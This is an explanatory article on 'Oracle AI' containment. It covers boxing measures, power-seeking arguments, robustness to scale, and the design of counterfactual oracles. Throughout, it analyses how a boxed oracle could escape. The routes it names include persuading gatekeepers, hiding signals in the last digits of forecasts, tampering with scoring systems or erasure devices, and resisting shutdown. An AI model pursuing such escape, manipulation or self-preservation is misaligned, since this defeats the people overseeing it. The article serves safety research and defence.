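# Oracle AI and the box: when a question-answering AI is safe only while containment holds, and how to find where it would fail

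## What is an Oracle AI, and what does its box consist of?

An Oracle AI, or oracle, is an artificial intelligence whose only permitted effect on the world is the answers it gives to questions. People decide what to do with those answers. Researchers proposed this arrangement as a way to live with superintelligence, meaning a machine far better than people at reaching its goals. Such a machine would have great power to steer events, and its designers might have given it the wrong goals. If it can only answer questions, mistakes in its goals should matter less. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines ways of keeping such a system under control.

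Bostrom contrasts the oracle with a genie, which carries out its owner's commands, and a sovereign, which acts in the world on goals of its own. Suppose a health ministry wants to eliminate malaria. An oracle would tell officials which candidate vaccine is most likely to work. A genie, told to end malaria, would start making and shipping the vaccine. A sovereign would act without orders and might decide that something else mattered more. *Superintelligence 15*, an online reading group's summary of a chapter in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a pocket calculator as an oracle for one narrow subject. The calculator has no goals, but an oracle could also be an agent, which pursues a goal and can act on it only by answering questions. The safety worries are mostly about oracles of this kind.

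Many writers treat "oracle" and "boxed oracle" as the same thing, a habit that the editors of Arbital, an online reference work on making AI do what people intend, remark on. It helps to keep them apart: "oracle" names what the system may do, and "box" names whatever holds it to that. (Computer scientists also use "oracle" for an imaginary device that solves a given problem instantly. That is a different subject.)

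### Why a question-answerer might seek control

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) models the oracle as a reward maximiser, a system that receives a numerical reward and picks the action it expects to bring the most reward. "Want" and "prefer" are shorthand for this selection and imply nothing about feelings.

The worry about such systems applies even when their task is harmless. Omohundro (2008) argued that, without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and gather resources in ways that harm other people. His later paper *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) explains the resistance to being turned off. A robot can't play chess while it is off, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess has a reason to stay on. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised this into the instrumental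 convergence thesis, which holds that certain intermediate aims, such as staying in existence and keeping one's goals unchanged, help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Agents can do this without a survival instinct, which Bostrom compares to the way people file tax returns without any drive to do so, because trouble with the tax office would interfere with their other goals.

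Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put part of this into mathematics. They describe the world as a set of states, with a reward attached to each, and measure an agent's power in a state *s* by how well it could do from there on average over many possible rewards:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here V\* is the total reward that the best possible plan would earn from *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* already, which the agent can no longer influence. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E takes the average over the possible rewards. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent has only one future, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can settle in either of two states will choose the better one, so its power is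 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With *n* states to choose from, its power is *n*/(*n* + 1).

Their theorems extend the pattern. Suppose the futures reachable from one state include a relabelled copy of the futures reachable from another. Then, for any assignment of rewards, at least as many ways of shuffling those rewards among the states favour the state with more options as favour the other. Shutdown usually ranks last because it leaves the fewest options. The result applies to optimal plans, and Turner and colleagues leave extending it to trained systems for later work.

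An oracle's goal is a high score for its answers, and more computing power and data would help it answer well. LessWrong's entry gives an extreme example, based on an argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky: an oracle could work out that turning all the matter outside its box into computing hardware would make its answers more accurate.

Critics object most strongly to the step from "power would be useful" to "the system will take it". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would serve many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that artificial agents would lack any such competing concern, and he thinks neither the informal arguments nor the theorems show this. A count over shuffled rewards is weak evidence about an agent that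 has one particular set of rewards. He illustrates the problem with Dreamland, a large network of harmless, sheep-counting states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland replaces the "off" state, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either adding Dreamland is an easy way to remove the danger, or a clever agent would see that all its states are much the same, in which case counting options was a poor guide to begin with.

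Thorstad's objection is strong against confident forecasts of what future systems will do, but weaker against the work on oracles, because Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume the worst. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that escape brings it the highest possible reward, reasoning that a design that copes with the hardest case will cope with easier ones. In their very simple model, the oracle starts with a question and chooses one output from a list *o*₁, *o*₂, …, *o*ₙ, *e*. The ordinary outputs lead to the end of the run. The output *e* is an answer that eventually gets the oracle released, perhaps because it persuades or deceives whoever reads it. An intelligent oracle picks *e* because escape brings the highest reward.

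An episode is one run, from the question to the final reward. An episodic oracle maximizes only the reward within the current episode, so it has no incentive to distort an answer to get a larger reward in a later one. Its safety therefore depends heavily on how long an episode lasts and what can happen before it ends.

### What the box consists of

The box is everything meant to stop the oracle from affecting the world except through its permitted answers. It includes the hardware, the room, the network connections (or lack of them) and the procedures people follow. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong's companion to the 2012 paper, starts with how prisons isolate people and broadens the discussion from there.

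The box starts with physical isolation. The computer might sit in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, with no robot arms and as few moving parts as possible, so that it cannot start building things. Armstrong would even use a concrete bunker, with explosives around the cage and a human gatekeeper ready to detonate them. He prefers crude barriers to clever ones because a superintelligence might use a blinking light to hack an advanced electronic lock, but it cannot break through a wall without limbs.

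The box also includes the channel for the oracle's answers. Its operators can restrict this channel, in the extreme case to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", which would slow any attempt to manipulate the reader. But every further question and every extra digit in a reply gives the oracle another chance to pass a hidden message. Armstrong allows that a more detailed answer may still be preferable if it saves several follow-up questions.

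Restricting the oracle's inputs helps less. A superintelligence could infer a great deal from the wording of a question alone, and its operators can't calculate how much they have revealed. Armstrong ranks two other measures above input restriction. The operators can reset the oracle after each run, wiping what it has stored, which rules out some kinds of long-term plan. They can also run it on a simulated computer inside another simulated computer, so that a program that breaks out of the inner one is still inside the outer one.

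The box also includes shutdown, and its timing can matter as much as its reliability. Operators can keep an off switch for emergencies, and can also make shutdown routine, for instance by ending the oracle's run after it produces an answer and before anyone reads it.

The last component is a set of rules for the people involved, including how to choose gatekeepers who are hard to corrupt and how far to trust the oracle's answers. Armstrong suggests asking only questions that people could solve for themselves given enough time, then checking perhaps a thousand of the answers thoroughly. The checkers should choose these answers at random after the oracle has responded, because if it could tell beforehand which questions they would test, it could be honest on those alone.

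Each component involves a claim that could be false, such as that no signal leaves the cage, that the reset erases everything, or that nobody sees the answer while the machine is running. If a design's safety argument depends on such a claim, the claim is a boxing assumption. The broadest is that the oracle can affect the world only through its answers, which Armstrong and O'Rourke assume at the outset. Designs add different narrower assumptions, even when they are meant to be safe at any level of capability.

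### Limiting what it can do, shaping what it wants

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom divide control methods into those that limit what the system can do, which they call capability control, and those that shape what it wants. Taking away an oracle's robot arms is an example of capability control because it leaves the oracle fewer ways to pursue its goals without changing those goals.

Motivational control changes the oracle's goals. In 2010, Armstrong proposed a method called utility indifference, which rewrites a system's goal so that the system is indifferent to the outcome of one chosen chance event. If this were applied to the explosives around the cage, the oracle would gain nothing by disarming them. Armstrong thought it more interesting to make an oracle indifferent to how its answers affect people.

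He expected most future progress to come from work on the AI's motivation, since people already had a fair idea of how to confine a machine. He saw a trade-off between two ways of setting that motivation. Training by reward can teach a system ideas that nobody knows how to write down, but nobody can then be sure what it has learned, and the training gives it practice in modelling the people who give the rewards. A goal written out explicitly is easier to check but much harder to produce.

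Some precautions fit neither heading because they are meant to catch bad behaviour early. Armstrong groups them as checks and balances. One is the random sampling of answers. Another is to ask several differently built oracles the same question without letting them communicate, since a lie would work only if they all told the same one. He doubts that leaving out forbidden prizes as bait would work, because a superintelligence would recognise the trap.

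### Why study oracles at all

Armstrong's main argument for oracles is that people with different values could agree on what makes one safe. Libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups would each want a free-acting AI to carry their own values, and each would think the others' version unsafe. But he argues that they would all describe a safe oracle as an AI that stays in its box and answers accurately. He roughly measures the difficulty of specifying each kind of AI by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of its shortest full description. A group's values take a very long description, so if a safe oracle can do without them, it should be many orders of magnitude easier to specify, although Armstrong does not intend the estimate literally.

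An oracle's goal is easier to specify only if "stays in its box and answers accurately" can be defined without bringing human values back in, and there is reason to doubt that it can. LessWrong's entry describes a taxonomy by Luke Muehlhauser, based on a draft by Daniel Dewey, in which an oracle with goals of its own is safe only if those goals are fully compatible with human ones. Building one would then be as hard as building any other safe AI. Armstrong concedes that a goal that provably keeps an oracle from harming people would be not much simpler to write than one that does so for a free agent. Even "staying in" is hard to define, since the definition must let the oracle's waste heat leave the box but not a laser beam. The argument from agreement therefore depends on the box. The goal can be modest while walls and procedures provide some of the safety, but it loses most of its advantage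 if it has to provide all of it.

Even imperfect precautions are worth having. An AI with access to a factory would have many physical ways to escape, and a good box removes them. The box can also be combined with other safeguards.

In their 2012 paper, Armstrong and his colleagues nevertheless concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but "still remains potentially dangerous". Armstrong worried most about social engineering, which means manipulating people to get what one wants. In informal experiments, human players have talked their way out of an imaginary box, and a superintelligence should be better at it. It could sway even an altruistic gatekeeper by promising a world without poverty or disease. It could also supply a brilliant technology with a hidden flaw, or become so useful that nobody dared to turn it off. All of these tactics work through the answers the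 oracle is allowed to give, so even the strongest walls would not stop them.

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, designers can keep the oracle from choosing *e* in two ways. They can box it by removing *e* from the list of possible outputs. The oracle would still choose *e* if it could, so it is safe only while every way of producing *e* stays blocked. Or they can leave *e* on the list and set the rewards so that escaping earns nothing, which gives the oracle no reason to use an opening if it finds one. But the reward system is itself a mechanism, and if the oracle or anyone else can tamper with it, the motive to escape may return.

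## What does it mean that an oracle is robust to scale only while the box holds?

A box that holds a weak oracle may not hold a stronger one, so anyone making a safety argument has to make clear how capable a system it covers. Capability here means how good a system is at finding actions that serve its goal. In *Robustness to Scale*, a short post on the AI Alignment Forum, Garrabrant (2018) named three ways a change in capability can break a design. He wanted designs to survive such a change, or at least to fail gracefully.

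### Scaling up, scaling down and relative scale

A design is robust to scaling up if its safety does not depend on the system staying below some level of capability. To check this, Garrabrant imagines what would happen if the system actually maximised whatever it is optimising for. The system may be clever enough to do its task in a way nobody foresaw, with disastrous results. Or its designers may have restricted it so that the best remaining way to do the task has a side effect they like, and a more capable system finds a way around the restrictions.

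An oracle restrained only by a box fails this check, because escape brings the highest reward in Armstrong and O'Rourke's model. A weak oracle might never find an answer that lets it escape, so it would get what reward it could by answering well. Its operators would see good behaviour in every test, but they could learn little from those tests about how a stronger version would behave.

A design is robust to scaling down if its safety does not depend on the system being capable enough. Garrabrant's example is a system that predicts people and takes only the actions those people would approve of. If its predictions are rough, the errors may multiply as it combines many predicted people, until it is pursuing a more or less random goal. He doubts that any design can keep working when the system is too weak, so he asks only that it fail gracefully.

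Armstrong and O'Rourke reason about an oracle that always picks the answer with the highest expected reward, but a system still in training tries some answers roughly at random. In *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles*, an online discussion of one of their designs, a participant worried that such a system might produce an escape message by accident. Another thought the chance was vanishingly small, since nothing in the design favours such messages. A weak oracle is more likely to give an ordinary wrong answer than an escape message. It might recommend the wrong malaria vaccine, for example, and a health ministry can guard against that by testing the vaccine.

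A design is robust to relative scale if it does not need its parts to be about equally capable. Suppose one part of a system suggests plans and another checks them for problems. If the first part improves faster, it may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses.

Adam Shimi, commenting under Garrabrant's post, doubted that this kind of robustness is as fundamental as the other two. He saw no general reason to expect the parts of a system to differ much in power, especially when engineers train them all by the same method. His point is fair for a planner and a critic that learn side by side. It doesn't apply to an oracle, because the people and simple automatic equipment it has to deal with don't improve when engineers give it more computing power.

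### An oracle that outgrows its scoring system or its readers

The scoring system automatically compares an oracle's answer with what happened and issues the reward. Suppose an oracle forecasts a share price, and a week later the scoring system looks up the real price. The oracle could earn a high score by forecasting accurately or by interfering with the scoring system so that any forecast counts as correct. If the oracle is too weak to interfere, its score measures its accuracy. A stronger oracle may be able to interfere, and then a high score no longer shows which method it used.

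The counterfactual oracle earns reward only when no person reads its answer. A critic in *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* asked whether it would score highest by answering correctly or by subtly modifying the machine to always match the oracle's output. People could not catch this by reading the answers, because the design forbids them to read any answer that earns a reward.

Another participant in the discussion suggested making the scoring system very simple. Its operators would collect the correct results before anyone saw the oracle's answer, and a basic formula would then measure the distance between the two. The oracle's arguments can't change the result of this calculation, so the formula doesn't have to become more intelligent as the oracle does. Designers could instead make the scoring system as intelligent as the oracle, but then they would have a second powerful system to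 control.

But the simplicity protects only the formula. The formula runs on a computer and needs a source for the real share price, which Armstrong and O'Rourke say the designers must define in advance. If the oracle can alter the computer or the source, it can raise its score without forecasting well. The gap in capability between the oracle and its scoring system is therefore harmless only while the box keeps the oracle from altering either.

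Designers cannot replace the oracle's human readers with a formula, because an oracle exists to tell people things. A more capable oracle would probably be more persuasive, but its readers would be no harder to persuade. Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs avoid relying on the readers' judgement. The counterfactual oracle gets no reward when people read its answer, so it has no reason to persuade them. The low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a short list of answers that people have already judged safe. Both designs still need the box, because an oracle that could send people other messages could use those to influence them instead of its official answer.

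### Armstrong's conditional claim

A commenter on Garrabrant's post argued that when a design is not robust to scale, it helps to understand clearly how it can fail. The commenter gave "my Oracle designs" as an example. They are robust to scale if the boxing assumptions hold and fail if those assumptions fail, so we know where the problems might lie. The commenter was almost certainly Armstrong. Armstrong (2016), in *Three Oracle designs*, had already posted a first draft of the work that became his paper with O'Rourke, and Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, wrote of "my counterfactual Oracle design".

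Armstrong's comment is more careful than the paper's conclusion because it states the assumption of perfect boxing alongside the claim. Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that their designs allow safer oracles at every level from low predictive ability up to potential superintelligence, provided that the tasks remain episodic and users take certain precautions when they run several oracles. They assume perfect boxing in their introduction, but a reader who turned straight to the conclusion would miss it.

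Some boxing assumptions can be written as equations. Armstrong describes an oracle that receives a history *h* of past predictions and observations, and then makes a prediction *p* about the next observation, *o*. On some occasions the operators erase the prediction so that nobody sees it. With *e* standing for this erasure, he requires that

P(*o* | *h*, *e*, *p*) = P(*o* | *h*, *e*, *p*′)

for every observation *o*, every history *h* and every pair of predictions *p* and *p*′. This means that once the operators have erased a prediction, it makes no difference to what happens next. Armstrong expects the equation to hold if the setup is well designed and no information leaks out.

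If the equation is true, no prediction can change the outcome, so even a superintelligence can do no better than forecast it accurately. This part of the argument therefore holds however intelligent the oracle is. But an equation cannot make a real machine leakproof. Suppose the computer's power consumption varies with the prediction, and somebody outside can measure it. Different predictions could then lead to different events, and the equation would be false. The oracle might now score better by choosing a prediction that influences the outcome, and a stronger oracle might discover this even if a weaker one never would.

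### How the risk moves to the box

Probability makes Armstrong's claim more exact. Let B mean that the box holds, so that every boxing assumption is true, and let C be the oracle's capability. "Harm" here covers only what the design is supposed to prevent, which is the oracle manipulating people or escaping. The overall probability of harm is then

P(harm | C) = P(harm | B, C) × P(B | C) + P(harm | not B, C) × P(not B | C)

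The first product is the risk from an oracle whose box holds, and the second is the risk from an oracle whose box has failed. Armstrong's claim is that P(harm | B, C) is zero for every value of C. If he is right, the first product disappears and the whole risk is

P(harm | C) = P(harm | not B, C) × P(not B | C)

Both remaining factors may grow with capability. A more capable oracle may find flaws in the box that a weaker one would miss, and may do more damage once it finds them.

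The risk of harm can rise quickly as an oracle gets stronger, even if its box stays the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a weak oracle's box has a 1% chance of failing, and that a failure has a 10% chance of leading to harm. The risk is 1% × 10%, or 0.1%. If those chances are 20% and 90% for a much stronger oracle in the same box, the risk is 18%, which is 180 times as high. Armstrong's claim is true in both cases, since neither oracle causes any harm while its box holds.

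To bring the stronger oracle's risk back down to 0.1%, its operators would need a box that failed only about 0.11% of the time. That is a ninth of the failure rate that was low enough for the weak oracle, because each failure is now nine times as likely to end in harm. The box therefore has to improve as the oracle does to keep the risk constant. Repeated use also adds to the risk. If each run carries a 0.1% risk and the runs are independent, the chance of harm at some point in 1,000 runs is about 63%.

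Armstrong's design is still useful, because a plain oracle can manipulate its readers through its answers even when its box is perfect. Suppose, again with an invented number, that without the design the stronger oracle would cause harm half the time when the box holds. Its total risk would be 50% × 80% from the cases where the box holds, plus the same 18% from the cases where it fails, or 58%. The design removes 40 of those 58 percentage points.

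The counterfactual design may also reduce the damage when a box fails. A leak is of little use to a counterfactual oracle that cannot also reach the scoring system, so the probability of harm depends on which boxing assumption is false. If the oracle causes no harm while every assumption holds, the total risk is at most the sum of the risks from each assumption failing. A safety claim that is conditional on these assumptions therefore shows where problems might lie. For example, if a leak has an 18% chance of occurring and then a 5% chance of leading to harm, it contributes 0.9% to the sum. If the oracle has a 2% chance of being able to reach the scoring system, and harm then follows 90% of the time, that contributes 1.8%, so the less likely failure deserves more attention.

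### Is moving the problem to the box an improvement?

*Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* argues that the design only moves the difficulty elsewhere. The conclusion that there will be no manipulation depends on assuming a scoring system and a container that a superintelligence cannot manipulate. To build them, the designers would have to out-engineer a superintelligence, and they would probably forget some unusual case. The critique also questions whether anyone could be sure of shutting the oracle down in time, since it needs at least a little time to think and might use that time to preserve itself somewhere else.

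Another participant replied that all of AI safety could be described as a contest of this kind. The critic answered that some proposals use an insight to make the system less likely to work against people in the first place, such as designing an AI to learn what a person wants by cooperating with them. The critic granted that the counterfactual oracle also contains an insight, but thought it unclear whether it would remove every incentive to manipulate.

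The critic is right that the difficulty moves, but engineers know better how to work on it in its new form. They can list the wires, memory and data sources that connect an oracle to its scoring system and remove some of them, whereas nobody can list all the ways an answer might influence its readers. This advantage shrinks as capability rises, because a more capable oracle is more likely to use a connection missing from the list.

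*Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022), from the AI company Conjecture, recommends a similar test for safety schemes, which is to imagine a weaker version of the scheme itself as well as a weaker AI. Its example is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI. If people understood everything an AI was thinking, they could catch every problem in advance, but that argument fails if their understanding is only very good. The argument that an oracle is safe inside a perfect box has the same weakness.

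A comment under Conjecture's post proposed going further and assuming that a capable adversary has taken over one part of the system and is using it to undermine the rest. This suits a box better than assuming random faults, since the box may fail because the oracle has searched for its weakest point. So an engineer who measured the failure rate with a weak oracle inside could not safely assume the same rate for a strong one.

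### How much robustness to demand

Garrabrant is very worried about any proposal that does not seem strongly robust to scale. He thinks AI capability is near the slow start of a logistic curve, before the steep rise, so large increases could come quickly, and he expects people to build the more powerful systems. But he also thinks robustness is very hard to achieve, so people may have to rely on systems that lack it. If they do, he wants them to know it and to avoid pushing those systems too far.

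For an oracle, this would mean setting a limit on capability. With the invented numbers above, operators might accept the weak oracle's 0.1% risk and refuse the stronger oracle's 18%. They would need a way to measure capability and some idea of how the box's chance of failing rises with it.

One commenter on Garrabrant's post was less concerned about scaling down, because engineers can test whether a component is well above the level at which the whole system would fail. The commenter also thought that there is often strong evidence about the relative capabilities of different parts. Their own scheme, they said, probably needed only the weak assumption that one more training update does not make a model much better. Another commenter replied that this may not be enough when two sides have different tasks, because one side may improve faster than the other. The first agreed that these are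 the interesting cases. An oracle and its readers would be one of them, since producing a persuasive answer and resisting it are different skills.

Tests can therefore show that an oracle is competent enough to be useful, or that its scoring system works against today's oracles. They are much weaker evidence about what happens as oracles become more capable. To test a box directly against a more capable oracle, engineers would first have to build that oracle and put it in the box.

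A commenter with a background in complex systems doubted even the designs that look robust, writing that in most cases, properties that seem not to depend on scale hold only across some orders of magnitude. This objection applies fully to the assumption that the box holds. A box is a physical object with a limited record of success against particular opponents, and that record gives little reason to expect it to hold against a far more capable one. The objection does not directly refute the claim that P(harm | B, C) is zero for every C, because that claim follows from the assumption and the rest of the model.

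## How does the counterfactual oracle remove the motive to escape, and where does it need the box?

Armstrong and O'Rourke claim that the way they reward a counterfactual oracle keeps it safe, however capable it becomes, as long as it is well boxed. In their model the most rewarding output is *e*, the answer that gets the oracle released. The oracle gets that reward only if somebody reads *e*, that person does something that frees the oracle, and the free oracle takes control of its own reward. The counterfactual design prevents the first step, because nobody reads the answer whenever the oracle can receive a reward.

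### One run, step by step

Suppose an investor wants to know how much profit, *F*, a company will make next year. Before she asks, she chooses a source for the true figure, such as the company's published accounts, and a formula for scoring a forecast against it. The oracle then produces its forecast, *o*, and the equipment stores it where nobody can see it.

Next, a random device decides whether the erasure event, *E*, occurs. Say it has a 1% chance. If it occurs, the investor never sees the forecast. The episode stays open until the company publishes its accounts, and then the scoring system compares *o* with *F* and issues the reward. In the other 99% of runs the oracle gets a reward of zero and its operators shut it down. Only then does the investor read the forecast. The whole reward rule is

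R = I_E × S(*F*, *o*)

Here S(*F*, *o*) is the score, and I_E equals 1 if the erasure event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. With 𝔼 for an expected value, to keep it apart from the event *E*, the expected reward for an answer *o* is

𝔼(R | *o*) = P(*E*) × 𝔼(S(*F*, *o*) | *E*)

The oracle can't change P(*E*), the chance of erasure, so it can raise its expected reward only by raising its expected score in the runs where nobody reads the answer. An answer that nobody reads can't alter the company's profit, so the oracle can raise that score only by forecasting the profit more accurately.

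The formula for S has to be a proper scoring rule, one whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its true expectation. Suppose the oracle gives the company a 70% chance of making no profit and a 30% chance of making 10 million, so the expected profit is 3 million. If the penalty were the size of the error, the average penalty would be 4.2 for a forecast of 3 but only 3 for a forecast of 0, so the oracle would answer 0. If the penalty is the square of the error, the average penalty is 21 for a forecast of 3 and 30 for a forecast of 0, and the oracle does best by answering 3.

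This works for any set of beliefs about the profit, because the expected squared error splits into two parts:

𝔼((*F* − *o*)² | *E*) = Var(*F* | *E*) + (𝔼(*F* | *E*) − *o*)²

The variance, Var(*F* | *E*), measures how uncertain the profit is and does not depend on the oracle's answer. The other part falls to zero when *o* = 𝔼(*F* | *E*). The best answer is therefore the profit the oracle expects given that nobody reads the answer.

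Now consider what *e* would earn. In an erased run the scoring system treats it as a forecast, and probably a bad one. In an unerased run somebody may read it and may even do as it suggests, but by then the oracle has received its zero and stopped running. So *e* can't beat an honest forecast. A more intelligent oracle will estimate the profit better, but its intelligence doesn't make *e* worth any more. (The reward itself is optional, since Armstrong found that a plain sequence predictor can take the same counterfactual approach without one.)

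### Self-fulfilling predictions

An investor might prefer a forecast that allows for the effect of publishing it, but an oracle rewarded when its published forecasts come true has a motive to influence what happens. It could do so with a self-fulfilling prediction, which comes true because somebody announced it. Armstrong's example is a forecast that a company's share price will fall to zero. Investors and customers believe it and lose confidence, and the company goes bankrupt, which makes the forecast perfectly accurate. An ordinary oracle might favour forecasts like this, because a bankrupt company's share price is much easier to predict than a healthy one's.

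Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their design on 26 fictional companies, using a small neural network with 128 hidden neurons. In this simulation, publishing a forecast changes a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been without one, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would make 6 without a published forecast, the best counterfactual forecast is 6, because that is the profit in the runs where nobody sees the answer. If the investor then publishes that forecast, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

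An oracle rewarded for matching the actual profit would look for a forecast *x* that satisfies *x* = 4.2 + 0.6*x*, which gives 10.5. If it announces 10.5, the company makes 10.5. This self-fulfilling forecast is exact, while the counterfactual one is 1.8 too low.

A participant in *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* made this complaint more generally, arguing that once people read the answers, they are no longer in the world the oracle was forecasting, and its forecasts can be arbitrarily wrong. Another hoped that such errors would be small, since the oracle isn't searching for answers with large effects, but an error of 1.8 in 7.8 isn't small. Still, the oracle gives an investor an honest forecast, and she can correct it if she knows roughly how the market reacts.

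Armstrong ran another simulation with a built-in way to cheat. In each turn, an oracle announced a number between −5 and 5, and then came a random outcome whose average depended on the announcement. He made the outcome match the announcement perfectly in a tiny region around 2.5, to represent hacking the equipment or tricking a person. An oracle that took its own influence into account and could try 101 different values found 2.5 and announced only that number from then on.

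Ignoring the influence didn't help either. Armstrong had one oracle announce the average of all the outcomes so far. In 69.3% of 1,000 trials it settled on 4, where outcomes varied so much that its average squared error was 16. In the rest it settled on −5, where its average squared error was 9.

The counterfactual oracle in the simulation used the same averaging method, but in a tenth of the turns, erasure replaced its announcement with 0, and it learned only from those turns. It soon settled on 1, the correct average outcome after an announcement of 0. The cheat of announcing 2.5 gained it nothing, because that number never reached the world in a turn the oracle learned from. The same method had failed in the other oracle, so the improvement came entirely from the choice of data. The simulation is no evidence that a real box would hold, though, because Armstrong wrote the erasure into a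 program in which nothing could leak.

### What the argument takes for granted

Erased answers have to stay hidden. In the investor's case, an erased run lasts until the company publishes its accounts, so the forecast may have to stay hidden for a year. If some trace of it gets out and affects the profit, the forecast becomes partly self-fulfilling. In the simulated company, if the forecast reaches the market in one erased run in ten, the answer with the smallest expected squared error moves from 6 to about 6.08. It moves to 6.62 if half of the erased forecasts leak, and reaches 10.5 only if all of them do. The failure is therefore gradual, at least when the market reacts as smoothly as it does here.

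The investor could also defeat the erasure herself. If her answer is erased and she asks again, the second answer will probably reach her and affect the profit, so the score for the first answer will depend on how people react to the second. One reader of Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper suggested that the oracle should assume that all its future answers would be erased too. A defender of the design replied that the oracle would then be forecasting a very strange world. With a 1% chance of erasure, the odds of losing three answers in a row are one in a million, and a person who had lost three might behave oddly out of frustration. The defender preferred to limit repeat questions.

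The oracle must also be unable to manipulate the scoring system, for example by slipping a false profit into the database of company accounts.

The operators must also switch the oracle off before anybody reads an answer, and no reward may arrive later. Another reader objected that an oracle could give the same escape message in reply to every question. Eventually somebody would read it in an unerased run, and the oracle would collect its maximum reward. The defender answered that the oracle cares only about reward within the current run, which ends before anybody reads the message. When the reader asked whether this just assumed that the AI would cooperate, the defender said that designers give the oracle its reward function, so they can write one that covers a single run. That answers the objection for an oracle that has the goal its designers wrote down, but a trained oracle might acquire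 goals that extend beyond the run, even in a perfect box.

A participant in *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* thought the shutdown was over-engineering, because an oracle whose reward function covers only the current step has no reason to care about later ones, whether or not anyone switches it off. Another participant liked the shutdown but couldn't see how it would give the oracle a short-term goal. The two safeguards are separate, since a short-term goal removes the oracle's reason to plan beyond the run, while the shutdown removes its opportunity to do so.

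Finally, the oracle must be unable to influence whether *E* occurs. Suppose its expected score is 0.9 if its answer is erased. With a 1% chance of erasure, its expected reward is 0.009. If it could rig the random device so that erasure always occurred, its expected reward would be 0.9, a hundred times as much. A formula with negative scores, such as minus the squared error, would instead give the oracle a motive to prevent erasure, because a reward of zero is better than any penalty. The random device therefore needs as much protection as the scoring system.

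### How small a leak would be enough

A leak that lets the oracle collect reward in unerased runs is more dangerous than one that reveals erased forecasts to the market. Perhaps the shutdown sometimes fails, so that the oracle is still running when somebody reads its answer, and that reader is able to set the reward. Let *d* be the probability that a manipulative answer earns the maximum reward of 1 in this way. Let *L* be the amount of score that the same answer loses in an erased run, compared with an honest one, and let ε be the probability of erasure. The manipulative answer wins when

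(1 − ε) × *d* > ε × *L*

The left side is the gain from manipulation in unerased runs, and the right side is the loss in erased runs. Rearranging the inequality shows that the gain exceeds the loss when *d* is greater than ε*L*/(1 − ε). With *L* = 0.5, the thresholds are as follows.

| Probability of erasure (ε) | Manipulation pays if *d* is above |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
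| 50% | 50% |

People who use an oracle want erasure to be rare, because they get no answer from an erased run. But rare erasure leaves very little margin for error, because the oracle's only reason to be honest comes from the erased runs, and at ε = 1% there are 99 unerased runs for each erased one.

A manipulative answer may also lower the score by much less than 0.5. Suppose the honest forecast is exactly 6 and the score is 1 minus the squared error. A forecast of 6.0137 would then lose less than 0.0002, and its last digits could carry a signal to an accomplice. At ε = 1%, that answer has a higher expected score than the honest one once *d* exceeds about one in 500,000. Rounding forecasts to whole numbers would remove those digits.

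The *d* in this calculation is the oracle's own estimate of the probability of a leak, which may be wrong. An oracle that wrongly believed there was a 1% chance of a leak would give manipulative answers even from a sound box, and people would read them. This is a reason to give the oracle good evidence that its box works, although a description of the box would also help it find any flaws.

Designers could widen the margin by giving the oracle a fixed reward in unerased runs instead of zero. If it receives 0.9 whatever it answers, honest forecasting is still its best policy, and successful manipulation gains it only 0.1. The threshold at ε = 1% rises tenfold, to about 5%. The fixed reward would also weaken the motive to tamper with the random device, since an erased run would be worth about the same as an unerased one. These benefits depend on equipment that cannot register a reward above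 1.

### Can it learn from so few scores?

The formulas describe an oracle that already knows how to find the best answer. Much of the 2019 discussion in *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* was about whether a system could learn to do this. One participant pointed out that the design provides very little feedback. With a 1% chance of erasure, the system needs about 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 scores. In the other 99,000 runs it receives zero whatever it answers, and the participant feared that these zeros might mislead it so badly that it never learned anything.

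In principle the zeros don't change which answer is best, but they make it harder to identify. Suppose a good forecast always scores 0.9 and a poor one always scores 0.5. With the zeros included, the averages are 0.009 and 0.005. The good forecast still has the higher average, but a system that simply averaged its rewards would need roughly 2,600 tries of each to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. If it ignored the zeros, about 300 tries of each would usually be enough, because both sets would very probably include an erased run.

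Another participant therefore suggested skipping the learning step in unerased runs, and the objector agreed that this would solve the problem. Armstrong's simulated oracle worked this way. The objector also accepted a suggestion to train the system until its forecasts are good, only then put it to use, and let it keep learning from occasional erased runs.

Slow learning also gives the system more time to produce an escape message by accident. The shutdown would not protect against this, because people would still read the message, which could even contain the source code for a successor. People read the answers from unerased runs, which make up nearly all runs and earn no reward. The design therefore rules out one suggested safeguard, which was that an accidental message would be harmless if people read only the answers that earned a reward.

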